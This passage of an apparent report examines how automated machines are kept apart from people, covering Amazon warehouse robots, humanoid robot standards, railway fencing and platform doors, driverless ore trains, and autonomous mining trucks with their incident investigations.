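Other counts are less favourable to the robots. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, cites a report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites. The investigative outlet Reveal found a gap of 50% for 2016 to 2019, as Engadget reported. The disagreement is probably due in part to definitions, since these counts of "serious" injuries appear to include those that put workers on light duty, which Burtch and colleagues class as non-severe. That can explain why the total rises, but perhaps not by how much. A 40%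 fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones produce a 50% increase overall only if non-severe injuries were initially more than three times as common. Robotic sites may also differ from the others in size, age and the goods they handle, which a simple comparison of rates ignores.

Some of the harm probably moved to the edge of the robot floor. Robots took over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting, and left people the repetitive work at the stations. Burtch and colleagues analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, with much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many items an hour. The increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest at busy times such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The fence and the robots stay the same all year, which suggests that the pace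 of work contributes to the injuries, although busy seasons also bring longer shifts and new workers.

The exposure model leaves out this harm because it counts only a machine's dangerous failures. A picker may strain a shoulder even if the robots nearby worked correctly all year. The fence is probably not to blame, because the employer sets the targets and could lower them, or let people rotate between jobs, without letting anyone onto the robot floor.

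### Humanoid robots

Speed and separation monitoring relies on a robot being safe once it has stopped. This is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright and can fall over if the power is cut. Prather and Keller (2025) point out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that locking its joints may not help, because the robot may not be balanced in that pose. They put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. A robot of that height could hit someone about 1.6 m away as it falls, which is farther than the 1.09 m in the worked case.

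An early version of Agility Robotics' robot Digit had its safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

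A controlled stop needs working balance software, which may be what has failed. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how far existing safety methods could go. At Siemens, they put a small humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area, with a conveyor closing off most of the sides and a light curtain across the open one. When someone interrupts the curtain, a safety controller commands the robot to stand still until an operator resets the system.

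Established methods could assess every step from the curtain to the controller sending the stop command. They could not certify the robot's response, because its balancing software is proprietary and runs on a computer that is not safety-rated. In an ordinary cell, two switches cut the power at this last step, and engineers know their failure rates well.

ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which had reached committee draft by mid-2026. ISO says the standard covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover homes. A second part, on deploying these robots in particular applications, is to follow. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would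 end in mid-2028.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoid robots to leave their cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. Agility unveiled its Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that the robot is due to ship in 2027 with a pendant that lets a supervisor stop one immediately.

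The company calls its goal "cooperative safety", which means that Digit 5 is supposed to share a space with people but keep a safe distance, rather than touch them harmlessly. When it detects someone nearby, it can stop or sit down. Sitting seems sensible because the robot might otherwise fall on them. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are still less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and a bigger risk to people nearby.

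All the Digit robots that Agility had deployed by mid-2026 worked behind physical barriers. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, from which it should be able to learn a lot about how often the robots fall. It can learn much less about how reliably a Digit detects a person walking up to it, because the barriers kept people away.

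## Railways and driverless trains

A train driver who sees someone on the track can seldom prevent a collision. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 386 m to stop:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{27.8^2}{2 \times 1} \approx 386\ \text{m}$$

If the driver spots a person 100 m ahead and brakes at once, the train is still going at about 86 km/h when it reaches them. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 51 km/h or less, and it can't swerve. The driver can sound the horn, but that helps only if the person hears it and gets out of the way.

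In the exposure model, harm begins with a machine's failure, but a train in perfect working order can kill someone standing on its track. More reliable trains therefore do little to protect people on the line. Nearly all of that protection has to come from keeping people off the right-of-way, the strip of land reserved for the railway.

### Fences, bridges and level crossings

In Britain, the *Railway Regulation Act 1842* required every railway company to put up and maintain "good and sufficient" fences along its whole line for the safety of the public. A fenced railway cuts farms and footpaths in two, so the *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act 1845* made companies build and maintain the gates, bridges, arches and passages that neighbours needed to keep using their land.

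Section 61 of the 1845 act, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, required gates on both sides of the railway where a bridleway crossed the track on the level, but allowed stiles instead where a footpath did. A stile keeps cattle off the track, but a walker can climb over it whether or not a train is coming, so the main safeguard is the walker's own attention. Some footpaths in Britain still cross railways this way.

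Some railways still have no fences. *The effectiveness of installing trackside fencing in preventing railway suicides* notes that most of the network in the Australian state of Victoria is unfenced.

Bridges and underpasses are the safest crossing points because people and trains never occupy the same space. A level crossing, where the road and the track meet at the same height, separates them only in time. Barriers close the road shortly before a train arrives and reopen it afterwards. If they block only the lane that leads onto the crossing, a driver can go around them in the other lane. Four-quadrant gates prevent this by closing both lanes on both sides of the track, and a raised strip down the middle of the road makes it harder to change lanes. According to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Greener Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress*, these measures have reduced driver violations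 by up to 98%. Because a slow car could be trapped between the gates, the exit gates usually close last.

The institute also reports that the United States has 12% fewer public crossings than in 2005 and 42% more crossings with gates. Deaths at crossings have fallen by 34% since 2000. Closing crossings and adding gates very likely contributed to that fall, though some of it may have other causes, such as changes in traffic.

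### The grades of automation

A metro is easier to close off than a country railway. It often runs in tunnels or on viaducts, and most people get near the track only at stations. This is a large part of why cities had driverless trains long before driverless cars.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines five grades of automation for urban trains. They differ in which jobs the staff on the train still do:

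| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with automatic protection against speeding and passing stop signals | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Automatic between stations | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Automatic | Technical system | Attendant on board |
| 4 | Automatic | Technical system | Automatic, with no staff needed on board |

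The important step for people near the track is from grade 2 to grade 3. A grade 2 train drives itself, but someone still sits at the front and watches the track. At grade 3 nobody has to, so the operator needs another way to keep people off the track or detect them there.

Platform doors are the main barrier between people and trains at stations. They form a wall along the edge of the platform, with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. They are a kind of interlocked gate, except that the train has to be present as well as stationary before the gate opens. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people off the track between stations. Staff in a control room monitor cameras remotely, talk to passengers, and can stop trains or cut the power to the track.

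Some driverless lines use intrusion detection instead of platform doors. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985, relies mainly on elevated track and on station sensors that stop trains when something falls onto the line. Sensors are cheaper than platform doors, but they work only if the train is still far enough away to stop.

Stockholm's metro shows how much the delay matters, although its trains have drivers. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* (Fredin-Knutzén, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that scans platform camera footage at 14 of the city's 100 metro stations. It raises an alarm when someone enters the track area or stands right at the platform edge. A safety officer checks the alarm, and a traffic controller then warns the driver, cuts the power and calls the emergency services.

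If all of that takes 20 seconds, a train at 60 km/h covers 333 m before it starts to brake and another 139 m while braking at 1 m/s². To stop in time, it would need the person to be on the track almost half a minute before it was due. A sensor wired directly to the brakes, with a one-second delay, would reduce this to about nine seconds. Both delays are invented for illustration. The Stockholm paper acknowledges this limitation. Most of the cases the system failed to prevent involved people who entered the track immediately before a train arrived.

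The results so far are encouraging but rest on few cases. In the 47 quarters before the system started, trains struck 55 people at the 14 stations in suicides or suicide attempts, an average of 1.17 a quarter. In the next four quarters they struck two, compared with the four or five expected at the old rate. Such incidents rose slightly at the other 86 stations over the same period. After adjusting for this, Fredin-Knutzén and colleagues estimated a fall of about 70%. The operator had chosen the 14 stations because they had more trespassing than others, and unusually high numbers tend to fall somewhat without any intervention.

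### Deaths before and after platform doors

Most studies of platform doors count suicides. This is a demanding test of the doors, because a barrier that stops someone trying to get past it should also stop someone who stumbles or faints.

*The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides* analysed monthly records from 121 stations in Seoul between 2003 and 2012. Because the stations got their doors at different times, the 2016 paper could compare stations with and without doors, as well as each station before and after installation. Suicide deaths fell by 89% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Doors that reached the ceiling eliminated these deaths, but half-height doors did not.

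The height of the doors also mattered in Shanghai. *Evaluating the effectiveness of platform screen doors for preventing metro suicides* (2019) covers 94 stations over ten years and reports an overall fall of 90.9% in suicides. The fall was 100% for full-height doors, 79.2% for doors 1.5 m high and 60.2% for doors 1.2 m high. Belur, Sherry and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* that suicides in Tokyo fell by 76% after the doors were installed, and that all seven that still occurred were at stations with half-height doors.

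The reduction was smaller in Hong Kong. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of barrier installation for preventing railway suicides*, Law, Yip and colleagues (2009) studied 76 deaths between 1997 and 2007 and found a 59.9% reduction. Some platforms still had no doors at the time, which probably explains much of the difference.

A barrier at one station might move deaths to another. The Hong Kong and Shanghai studies found no significant shift to platforms without doors, but the Hong Kong data included only 76 deaths, so a modest shift there would be hard to detect. None of the studies could show whether people turned to other methods of suicide.

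Seoul's own figures suggest that the effect lasted. The Asia Business Daily's *20 Years of Installing Subway 'Platform Screen Doors'* reports that subway accident deaths averaged 37.1 a year from 2001 to 2009 and 0.4 a year from 2010 to 2024. There is no comparison group, but a 99% fall that lasts for 15 years is hard to attribute to anything other than the doors. The figures may understate the doors' effect, because many stations already had them in the last years of the earlier period.

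The doors need maintenance too, some of it from the track side. In May 2016 a train killed a 19-year-old contractor who was repairing a platform door alone at Seoul's Guui station. As with the robot cells, someone had to go inside the boundary to fix failed equipment, and the machine was still running.

Railways have long had to keep track workers away from trains. British gangs used to work on lines still open to traffic, while a lookout watched for trains and shouted a warning. The railway equivalent of lockout is to close the line during the work. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* says that the infrastructure company Network Rail has moved away from unassisted lookouts and that track work is now statistically safer, although near misses continue.

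### Where people still die

Few of the people who die in railway accidents are passengers. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) reports that 750 people were killed in 2024, of whom 16 (2.1%) were passengers. Another 492 (65.6%) were unauthorised people on railway premises, and 191 (25.5%) were users of level crossings.

The American pattern is similar. The National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries* reports 954 deaths in 2024, including 663 trespassers (69%) and two train passengers. Of all the deaths, 27% occurred at crossings. For 2025, Operation Lifesaver's *Trespassing Casualties by State* (2026) gives 789 trespass deaths, based on preliminary federal figures, and ABC17 News' *Train crossings continued to kill Missourians in 2025* reports 268 deaths at crossings. The trespass counts for the two years may use slightly different definitions, so the apparent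 increase is uncertain.

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Category of person in railway accident statistics* classifies someone who drives around a lowered barrier as a level-crossing user, not a trespasser. The European figures for crossing deaths therefore include people who broke the rules as well as people whose cars stalled. Neither the European nor the American totals include suicides. Eurostat lists 2,357 suicides separately for 2024, more than three times the number of accident deaths.

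Most of the remaining risk is therefore at the boundary, where people cross the tracks legally or illegally. But we can't tell from the totals how often fences fail, because they combine people who climbed a good fence with people who walked onto an open track. They also leave out how many people cross safely.

One Swedish study, described by Belur and colleagues, counted trespassers at the ends of platforms, where people can often step down onto the track, before and after the railway fenced those areas off. The average fell from 3.57 trespassers a month to 0.36. The number of people struck by trains fell from 1.11 a year to zero, but the change was too small to be statistically significant. Trespassing is common enough to show an effect within months, while deaths at a single station may take decades to show one.

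Fences also don't keep trains apart from each other. In October 2026 one train ran into the back of another in Spain, killing at least 68 people. That is more than four times the total number of passenger deaths in the EU in 2024. Kent (2026), in *What caused the deadly train crash in Spain?*, reports that the authorities blamed a computer failure and apparent human error. Signalling has to prevent such collisions by letting only one train at a time into each stretch of track, and it can fail even on a fully fenced line.

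### Rio Tinto's trains in the Pilbara

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trains in the Pilbara, a thinly populated region of Western Australia. According to MQ World, about 50 of them have carried iron ore from its mines to the coast since 2019, using a system called AutoHaul. Controllers supervise the trains from Perth, about 1,500 km away.

The network is far too long to enclose like a metro, so protection is concentrated at the level crossings. Rio Tinto says it has upgraded all the public ones and fitted them with cameras. These crossings are difficult to protect because heavy trains take so long to stop. As an illustration, a loaded ore train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 0.2 m/s² would need more than 1.2 km to stop, a distance it covers in about 56 seconds at full speed. For a sensor to stop the train in time for a stalled truck, the crossing has to be closed and checked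 almost a minute before the train arrives. The longer wait gives drivers more reason to go around the barrier.

The rear wagons of a driverless train derailed on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine in September 2022, according to the Australian Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident*. Another derailment followed in June 2023, and an empty train derailed in February 2024. None of these derailments injured anyone. ICT Career's *Driverless train derails* reports that after one derailment, on a line that only Rio Tinto uses, the rail regulator's preliminary view was that the onboard safety systems had worked as intended.

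On 13 May 2024, a train sent to recover a broken-down ore train ran into it about 80 km from the town of Karratha. *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia* reports that the crash affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, but that nobody was nearby. The regulator first enquired about the signalling system and whether people had followed it, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024). Rio Tinto said its signalling, software and procedures were safe. But it suspended a procedure called "on-site override" during the investigation, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*.

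The name suggests that on-site staff could take over from the automatic system. If so, the accident resembles many in robot cells, which also happened while someone was dealing with a breakdown. But the cause is not settled, and the override may not have contributed.

Remoteness protected people in all of these accidents. It also gives controllers options they would not have in a city. In November 2018 a loaded ore train belonging to another mining company, BHP, ran away in the Pilbara after its driver got off to inspect it. BHP derailed the 42,500-tonne, 2.86 km train on purpose, destroying two locomotives, 245 ore cars and 2 km of track, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022). Nobody was hurt. Near a town, the controllers would have had to choose between letting the train run and derailing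 it beside people's houses.

MQ World takes the lack of injuries as a sign that automation makes mining safer. Automation may do this by removing drivers from the trains, since a driver in one of the locomotives could have died in the 2024 collision. But the lack of injuries is weak evidence of how safely such trains would run through a suburb, because so few people were close enough for a failure to hurt them.

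### The price of a closed line

Separation is expensive where people already live on both sides of the track. In Florida, the passenger railway Brightline shares a corridor that has 327 road crossings in 195 miles, about one per kilometre. Replacing them all with bridges would cost billions of dollars, even at ten million per bridge. The US government has instead put $42 million into safety work along the corridor, including better crossings and 33 miles of fencing. Mass Transit's *Brightline trespassing incidents, train vehicle collisions down 30% year over year* (2026) reports that the project had upgraded just over half of the crossings by June 2026. The 30% fall in trespassing incidents and collisions is promising, but accident numbers vary a lot from year to year.

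Cost also affects the choice of platform doors. *Suicide patterns on the London Underground railway system, 2000–2010* cites a finding from Seoul that full-height doors cost 120–150% more to install than half-height ones. An operator with a fixed budget could therefore fit half-height doors at more than twice as many stations. Among equally dangerous stations, this would prevent more deaths in total if the doors worked as well as Shanghai's 1.5 m doors. Full-height doors would make more sense at a few stations with far more deaths than the rest. Seoul's city government says that platform doors also reduce electricity costs by 16.7 billion won each summer by keeping cooled air on the platforms.

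Keeping people off the tracks makes those who live beside the line walk farther. If the nearest footbridge is 600 m away, reaching a shop directly across the track means walking 1.2 km, which takes about 14 minutes, while cutting across the rails takes a few seconds. Canada had 69 rail deaths in 2024, its highest total in ten years, and officials attributed 81% of them to trespassing. Safety organizations there report more people taking shortcuts, according to Global News' *Experts urge caution amid rising rail fatalities in Canada* (2025).

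A higher fence makes the shortcut harder, but people can cut holes in the fence, and the legal route is still just as long. Another footbridge where people already cross may work better than another kilometre of fence. The reasoning was similar in the 1845 act, which treated bridges and gates for farmers as part of the cost of building the railway.

Trespassing delays trains even when nobody gets hurt, because operators stop them to protect people on the line. RSSB's *Trespass and suicide*, from Britain's rail safety body, records 17 trespass deaths in 2024/25 and 1.2 million minutes of delay, 31% more than the year before. A driverless line with sensitive intrusion detection may stop even more often, since a sensor can react to a fox or a plastic bag as well as to a child. If false alarms become frequent, the operator will be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

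## Automated mines

A large haul truck in an open-pit mine can carry 290 tonnes of rock or more and crush an ordinary pickup. Many mines now run such trucks without drivers, in an area that people mostly stay out of. But people still have to enter to spray the roads with water to keep the dust down, level them with graders, and repair trucks that have stopped. An automated mine is therefore a place of mixed operation, where autonomous machines work alongside people or vehicles driven by people.

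### How a driverless haul truck works

A driverless truck follows a map. Surveyors measure the pit and its roads, and planners in the control centre use the survey to lay out lanes, intersections and turning loops in the control system. The system assigns each truck a route, and a controller supervises the fleet. At any moment a truck may drive only a certain stretch of its route, shown on screens as a "permission line" ahead of the truck.

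The trucks drive themselves only inside a marked autonomous zone. Other vehicles enter it at set points, with the control centre's permission. Every staffed vehicle in the zone carries a unit that reports its position, and the control system draws a safety bubble around the vehicle. If the bubble touches a truck's permission line, the truck brakes. A screen in each staffed vehicle shows the driver where the trucks are and where they are about to go.

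Some obstacles, such as fallen rocks, have no location unit. Trucks detect them with sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A truck that loses contact with the network stops.

### Permission instead of a fence

Like the belt that workers wear on Amazon's robot floors, the safety bubble creates a moving exclusion zone, in this case around a vehicle. Unlike a fence, which protects even a visitor who knows nothing about the robot behind it, a bubble protects a driver only if the location unit works, the network carries its signal, and the map matches the ground. Because the bubble surrounds the vehicle rather than the person, a mechanic who climbs out of a pickup still relies on the pickup's bubble.

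Underground mines can come closer to fencing people out because a tunnel has few entrances. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes the Finch diamond mine in South Africa, which by 2006 had an access control system that kept unauthorized people out of its automated production area.

A mine that kept out every water cart would still have people at the loading point. According to Australia's Mining Monthly, no manufacturer has automated loading, so each truck has to drive up to an excavator with an operator in the cab. At the Goonyella mine in Queensland, a driverless truck reversed into a staffed excavator after the truck's communications came back. Excavators are usually the largest machines in the pit, and this one suffered little damage. The state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate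 told mines to review how they restart trucks after an outage.

### Stopping distance

A truck needs room to stop when something crosses its path. At 50 km/h, or 13.89 m/s, with a response time of one second and braking at 2.5 m/s², the distance is:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.89 \times 1 + \frac{13.89^2}{2 \times 2.5} \approx 52\ \text{m}$$

This is enough for a parked vehicle. But the truck takes 6.6 seconds to stop, and a water cart coming the other way at 40 km/h covers another 73 m in that time. Unless the cart brakes too, the separation distance has to be about 125 m.

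A truck needs more distance to stop on a wet road. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 110 m instead of 52 m, even for a parked vehicle. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a University of Queensland white paper, analyses 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In ten of them, trucks lost traction, typically on wet roads. One truck slid on an apparently overwatered ramp and came to rest against an earth bank. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

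Controllers can't see how slippery a road is, so they can slow the trucks down only after someone in the pit tells them. The water carts and their drivers are therefore both a hazard in the zone and part of what keeps it safe.

### The Western Australian codes and ISO 17757

Western Australia has had a code of practice for driverless mining vehicles since 2015, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. A court may use the code as evidence of what a mine operator should have known and done. An operator can comply in some other way if the result is at least as safe.

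The code recommends separating the autonomous fleet from staffed operations "where possible", controlling who enters, and considering separate roads for light vehicles such as pickups. An automated mine should be at least as safe as a conventional one even when communications fail, and a faulty system should shut down into a safe condition. The code also recommends change management, in which an authorized person approves each change to the system before it takes effect, and the mine tests the result and keeps a record.

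The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (August 2026) is a newer code that covers mine traffic in general. State law treats roads and other areas where vehicles operate as a "principal mining hazard", one that could reasonably kill several people. Operators must have a plan for managing it and must develop controls that eliminate or reduce interactions between different types of vehicles and between vehicles and pedestrians. This is firmer than the 2015 recommendation, because "must" in these codes refers to a legal requirement. But operators can comply by only reducing the interactions, so mixed operation remains legal. The department also warns that traffic documents alone do not reduce the risk.

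The international standard is ISO 17757, whose 2019 edition covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving. It sets safety requirements for the machine and for the systems it relies on, such as positioning, digital maps, obstacle detection and communications. Western Australia's working group met the ISO committee in September 2014, while both were drafting, to keep their documents consistent.

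Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think such standards and guidelines pay too little attention to how people and the technology work together. The 2015 code supports this criticism because it excludes remote operations centres, where mining companies are increasingly moving their controllers.

### The water cart collision

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision in August 2014 involving a mismatch between a control system's map and the markings on the ground. Driverless trucks were hauling waste rock at an open pit during a night shift. The control room operator directed one truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked them on the ground.

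A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn. When the driver realized this and tried to get out of the way, the vehicles still collided. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not respond in time. A truck at that speed needs about 36 m to stop, given the response time and braking of the worked case. WorkSafe WA also blamed poor change management, because the mine had released the loop for use without telling the people who drove there.

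The cart had a screen on which the driver could follow the truck's path. WorkSafe WA notes only that the driver was not fully aware of that path at the time. Looking at a screen takes a driver's eyes off the road, and a driver who sees no intersection ahead has little reason to check for a turning truck. A painted line or a sign marking the intersection might have prompted the driver to check the screen.

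Encroachments of this kind are the most common type of incident in the 53 summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed. In 18 of them, a staffed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and made the truck brake, and in seven of those 18 the two collided. Mines are more likely to report an encroachment that ends in a collision, so the true collision rate is probably below 39%.

Other autonomous machines have had similar accidents. In 2018 someone entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill rig, which then crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from a staffed drill. A year later, a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator that had travelled into its path at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, according to NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous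 dozer and an excavator*. Under the mine's rules, staffed machines should not work in an active bulldozer's slot, but this did not stop either machine.

Requiring permission to enter an area can also fail where all the trucks have drivers. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes another Western Australian case, in which supervisors in a light vehicle entered a single-lane controlled area without following the entry process. They had seen an empty truck pass through and assumed the area was safe. A loaded truck collided with them as they were leaving.

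### The trucks that drove off

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, describes the second well-documented incident. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage for part of a mine failed. Two driverless trucks stopped, and two operators went out to board them and drive them away.

The trucks had stopped because staffed vehicles nearby had lost communications, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles kept the trucks stopped. The trucks were still connected and were in "exception mode", in which a truck applies its brakes but keeps its last command. People on site, however, believed that the trucks had lost communications and could not start again by themselves.

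Everyone thought the trucks were disabled, so someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last disconnected vehicle was deactivated, its bubble disappeared and nothing kept the trucks stopped. The operators were about to climb aboard when both trucks sounded their horns twice, the signal for moving forward, and set off. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

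The trucks had lights showing which mode they were in, but the operators did not notice the lights. DMIRS adds that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger. Another cause it lists is that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. The trucks' sensors did not detect a person about to board.

A robot cell must not restart just because its gate closes, but at the mine, removing the bubble was enough to restart the trucks. The horn gave the operators a second or two of warning, but a person on foot beside a truck that size may need longer. Exception mode works well for brief pauses in traffic, where a manual reset after every encroachment would bring the mine to a standstill, but it does not replace lockout when people approach on foot.

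DMIRS told mines to define the states in which a truck is safe to approach, make those states recognizable in the field, and keep people away from trucks without adequate controls. It also asked them to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody would need to board them.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues stress that everything in this incident functioned as designed. The same was true of a collision in 2018, in which a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it into the path of another. The restarted truck took a while to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay. An analysis limited to possible part failures would miss both cases. The researchers recommend methods that also examine how working parts interact with one another and with people.

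### Collisions, injuries and deaths

The most detailed independent comparison is *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), which examined 998 safety incidents at a Western Australian mine that used both driverless trucks and trucks with drivers. Between the financial years 2014 and 2018, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer. The most common hazard also changed, from drivers' lack of awareness to the condition of the road. Pascoe and colleagues concluded that automation had transformed the mine's risks rather than eliminated them.

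Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a much larger improvement, a fall of more than 90% in the overall incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine over four years. Both figures can be right, because the first compares two kinds of truck and the second compares the mine at the start and end of those four years. But replacing trucks that average 968 incidents with trucks that average 866 can't produce a 90% fall by itself. Much of the fall probably came from improvements over time, in the driverless system or in how the mine worked around it.

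Incident rates also understate one benefit of automation. A driver may get hurt when a truck slides off a wet road, but a driverless truck has nobody inside. Mining Technology reports that two driverless trucks, travelling at 27 km/h and 14 km/h, collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar with no workers present. Lightning struck another driverless truck and made a tyre explode. Mines had to report events like these even though human exposure, as defined in the exposure model, was zero or nearly zero.

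A recent simulation found a much bigger difference between the two kinds of truck. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) reports that the simulation used US accident records to model an open pit, and estimated the probability of a collision on the morning shift at 0.209 with drivers and 0.017 without. If these are probabilities per shift, the mine with drivers would have a collision about every five mornings, which is hard to believe. The ratio of about twelve to one may be more realistic, but it depends on assumptions about how rarely driverless trucks fail, and nobody has confirmed it in the field.

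Mining companies' figures are good too. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at sites with driverless trucks as at sites where people drive the trucks, and BHP has reported that Jimblebar continued to improve after the four years in the study. These companies have the best data, but they have a reason to present automation favourably. Rio Tinto's comparison is between different sites, which may differ in their roads and traffic as well.

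None of the truck incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe was fatal. Their summaries cover only one state and end in May 2021, so they can't show how many people driverless trucks have killed elsewhere or since then. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one of the two workers inside. Xinhua did not report whether the truck had a driver. Either way, location units and safety bubbles have to prevent this kind of accident.

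### How many driverless trucks there are

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, of which 3,843 were in China. The total includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so fewer were driving themselves. Mining Technology reported the market research company's earlier counts as 2,080 in July 2024 and 3,832 in July 2025. The forecast at that time was close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, and the July 2026 count was already well above that. China accounted for about 95% of the increase since July 2025.

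Manufacturers and technology suppliers publish their own totals. EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks, according to Skillings. *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives CiDi's total as more than 1,900, and Singh reports that Komatsu put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in April 2026. These three companies' combined figures exceed GlobalData's worldwide count, even though they leave out other large suppliers. Deliveries include trucks that are not yet working or have already retired, and two companies may count the same truck if one built the vehicle and the other its driving system.

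The growth has been fastest in China, which now has about two thirds of the trucks, but outsiders know little about safety there. When Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident data worldwide in 2023, they found detailed descriptions only from Australian jurisdictions. Chinese mines may be just as safe as Australia's, but the published Australian record can't establish that, particularly if the Chinese mines use different trucks and different rules for entering the zone.

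### The people who remain

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues expect automation to make mining safer overall, but they found that it makes some of the remaining jobs harder. One controller described looking after 25 trucks on average, with a single planner to build their routes, where there had once been 40 drivers who could think for themselves. If each truck needed two minutes of attention an hour, 25 trucks would take up 50 minutes, but the work arrives unevenly. A network outage, a sliding truck and a breakdown can coincide while people in the pit radio and phone for permission to enter.

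Some controllers went six hours or a whole shift without a break because nobody could replace them. They also had to write reports by hand on matters the system had already recorded. When exhausted controllers quit, the rest have more work and are harder to release for training. The staffing problem is also a safety problem, because a tired controller may approve an entry too quickly or set a boundary incorrectly.

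Drivers in the pit also have trouble with the screens meant to protect them. One came within about four metres of a truck while looking at a screen between the front seats. Another misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from the truck. A third was still zooming out to find a truck's permission line when the truck's headlights turned towards the driver's vehicle. All three had the information in front of them, but not in a form they could use in a few seconds at an intersection.

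Some drivers may also trust the trucks too much. One drove through an intersection less than ten metres from a truck that had braked to avoid a collision, and did not stop or report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver was counting on the truck to stop. Drivers can get into this habit because the truck nearly always stops in time on a dry road, but it might slide on a wet one.

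They want mining companies to consider these problems when buying the equipment, and to require suppliers to provide a plan for how people will work with it. They also call for better screens, lighter workloads in control rooms and more training, both for new roles and whenever the system changes. Automating more vehicles would also help, because people would have fewer reasons to enter. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that driverless water carts and light vehicles are on the way, but they saw no sign of driverless excavators.

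## Lanes reserved for self-driving vehicles

A mine's operator can decide who drives on its roads, but nearly anyone with a licence can drive on a public motorway. So planners who want to separate self-driving vehicles from other motorway traffic usually propose reserving one lane for them. Such a lane resembles a railway right-of-way, except that vehicles can move between it and ordinary roads.

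A reserved lane protects fewer people than the fence around a robot cell, because a self-driving car usually has passengers. If the car's steering fails, a barrier beside the lane may keep it from hitting other drivers, but the passengers can still get hurt.

### The automated highway programme

In 1991 the US Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and to have the first road or test track operating by 1997. According to *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a Transportation Research Board review that the department requested, nine organizations formed a consortium in 1994. Its members included General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and California's transport department. The consortium had three years to stage a demonstration and seven to choose a design for "hands-off, feet-off" driving.

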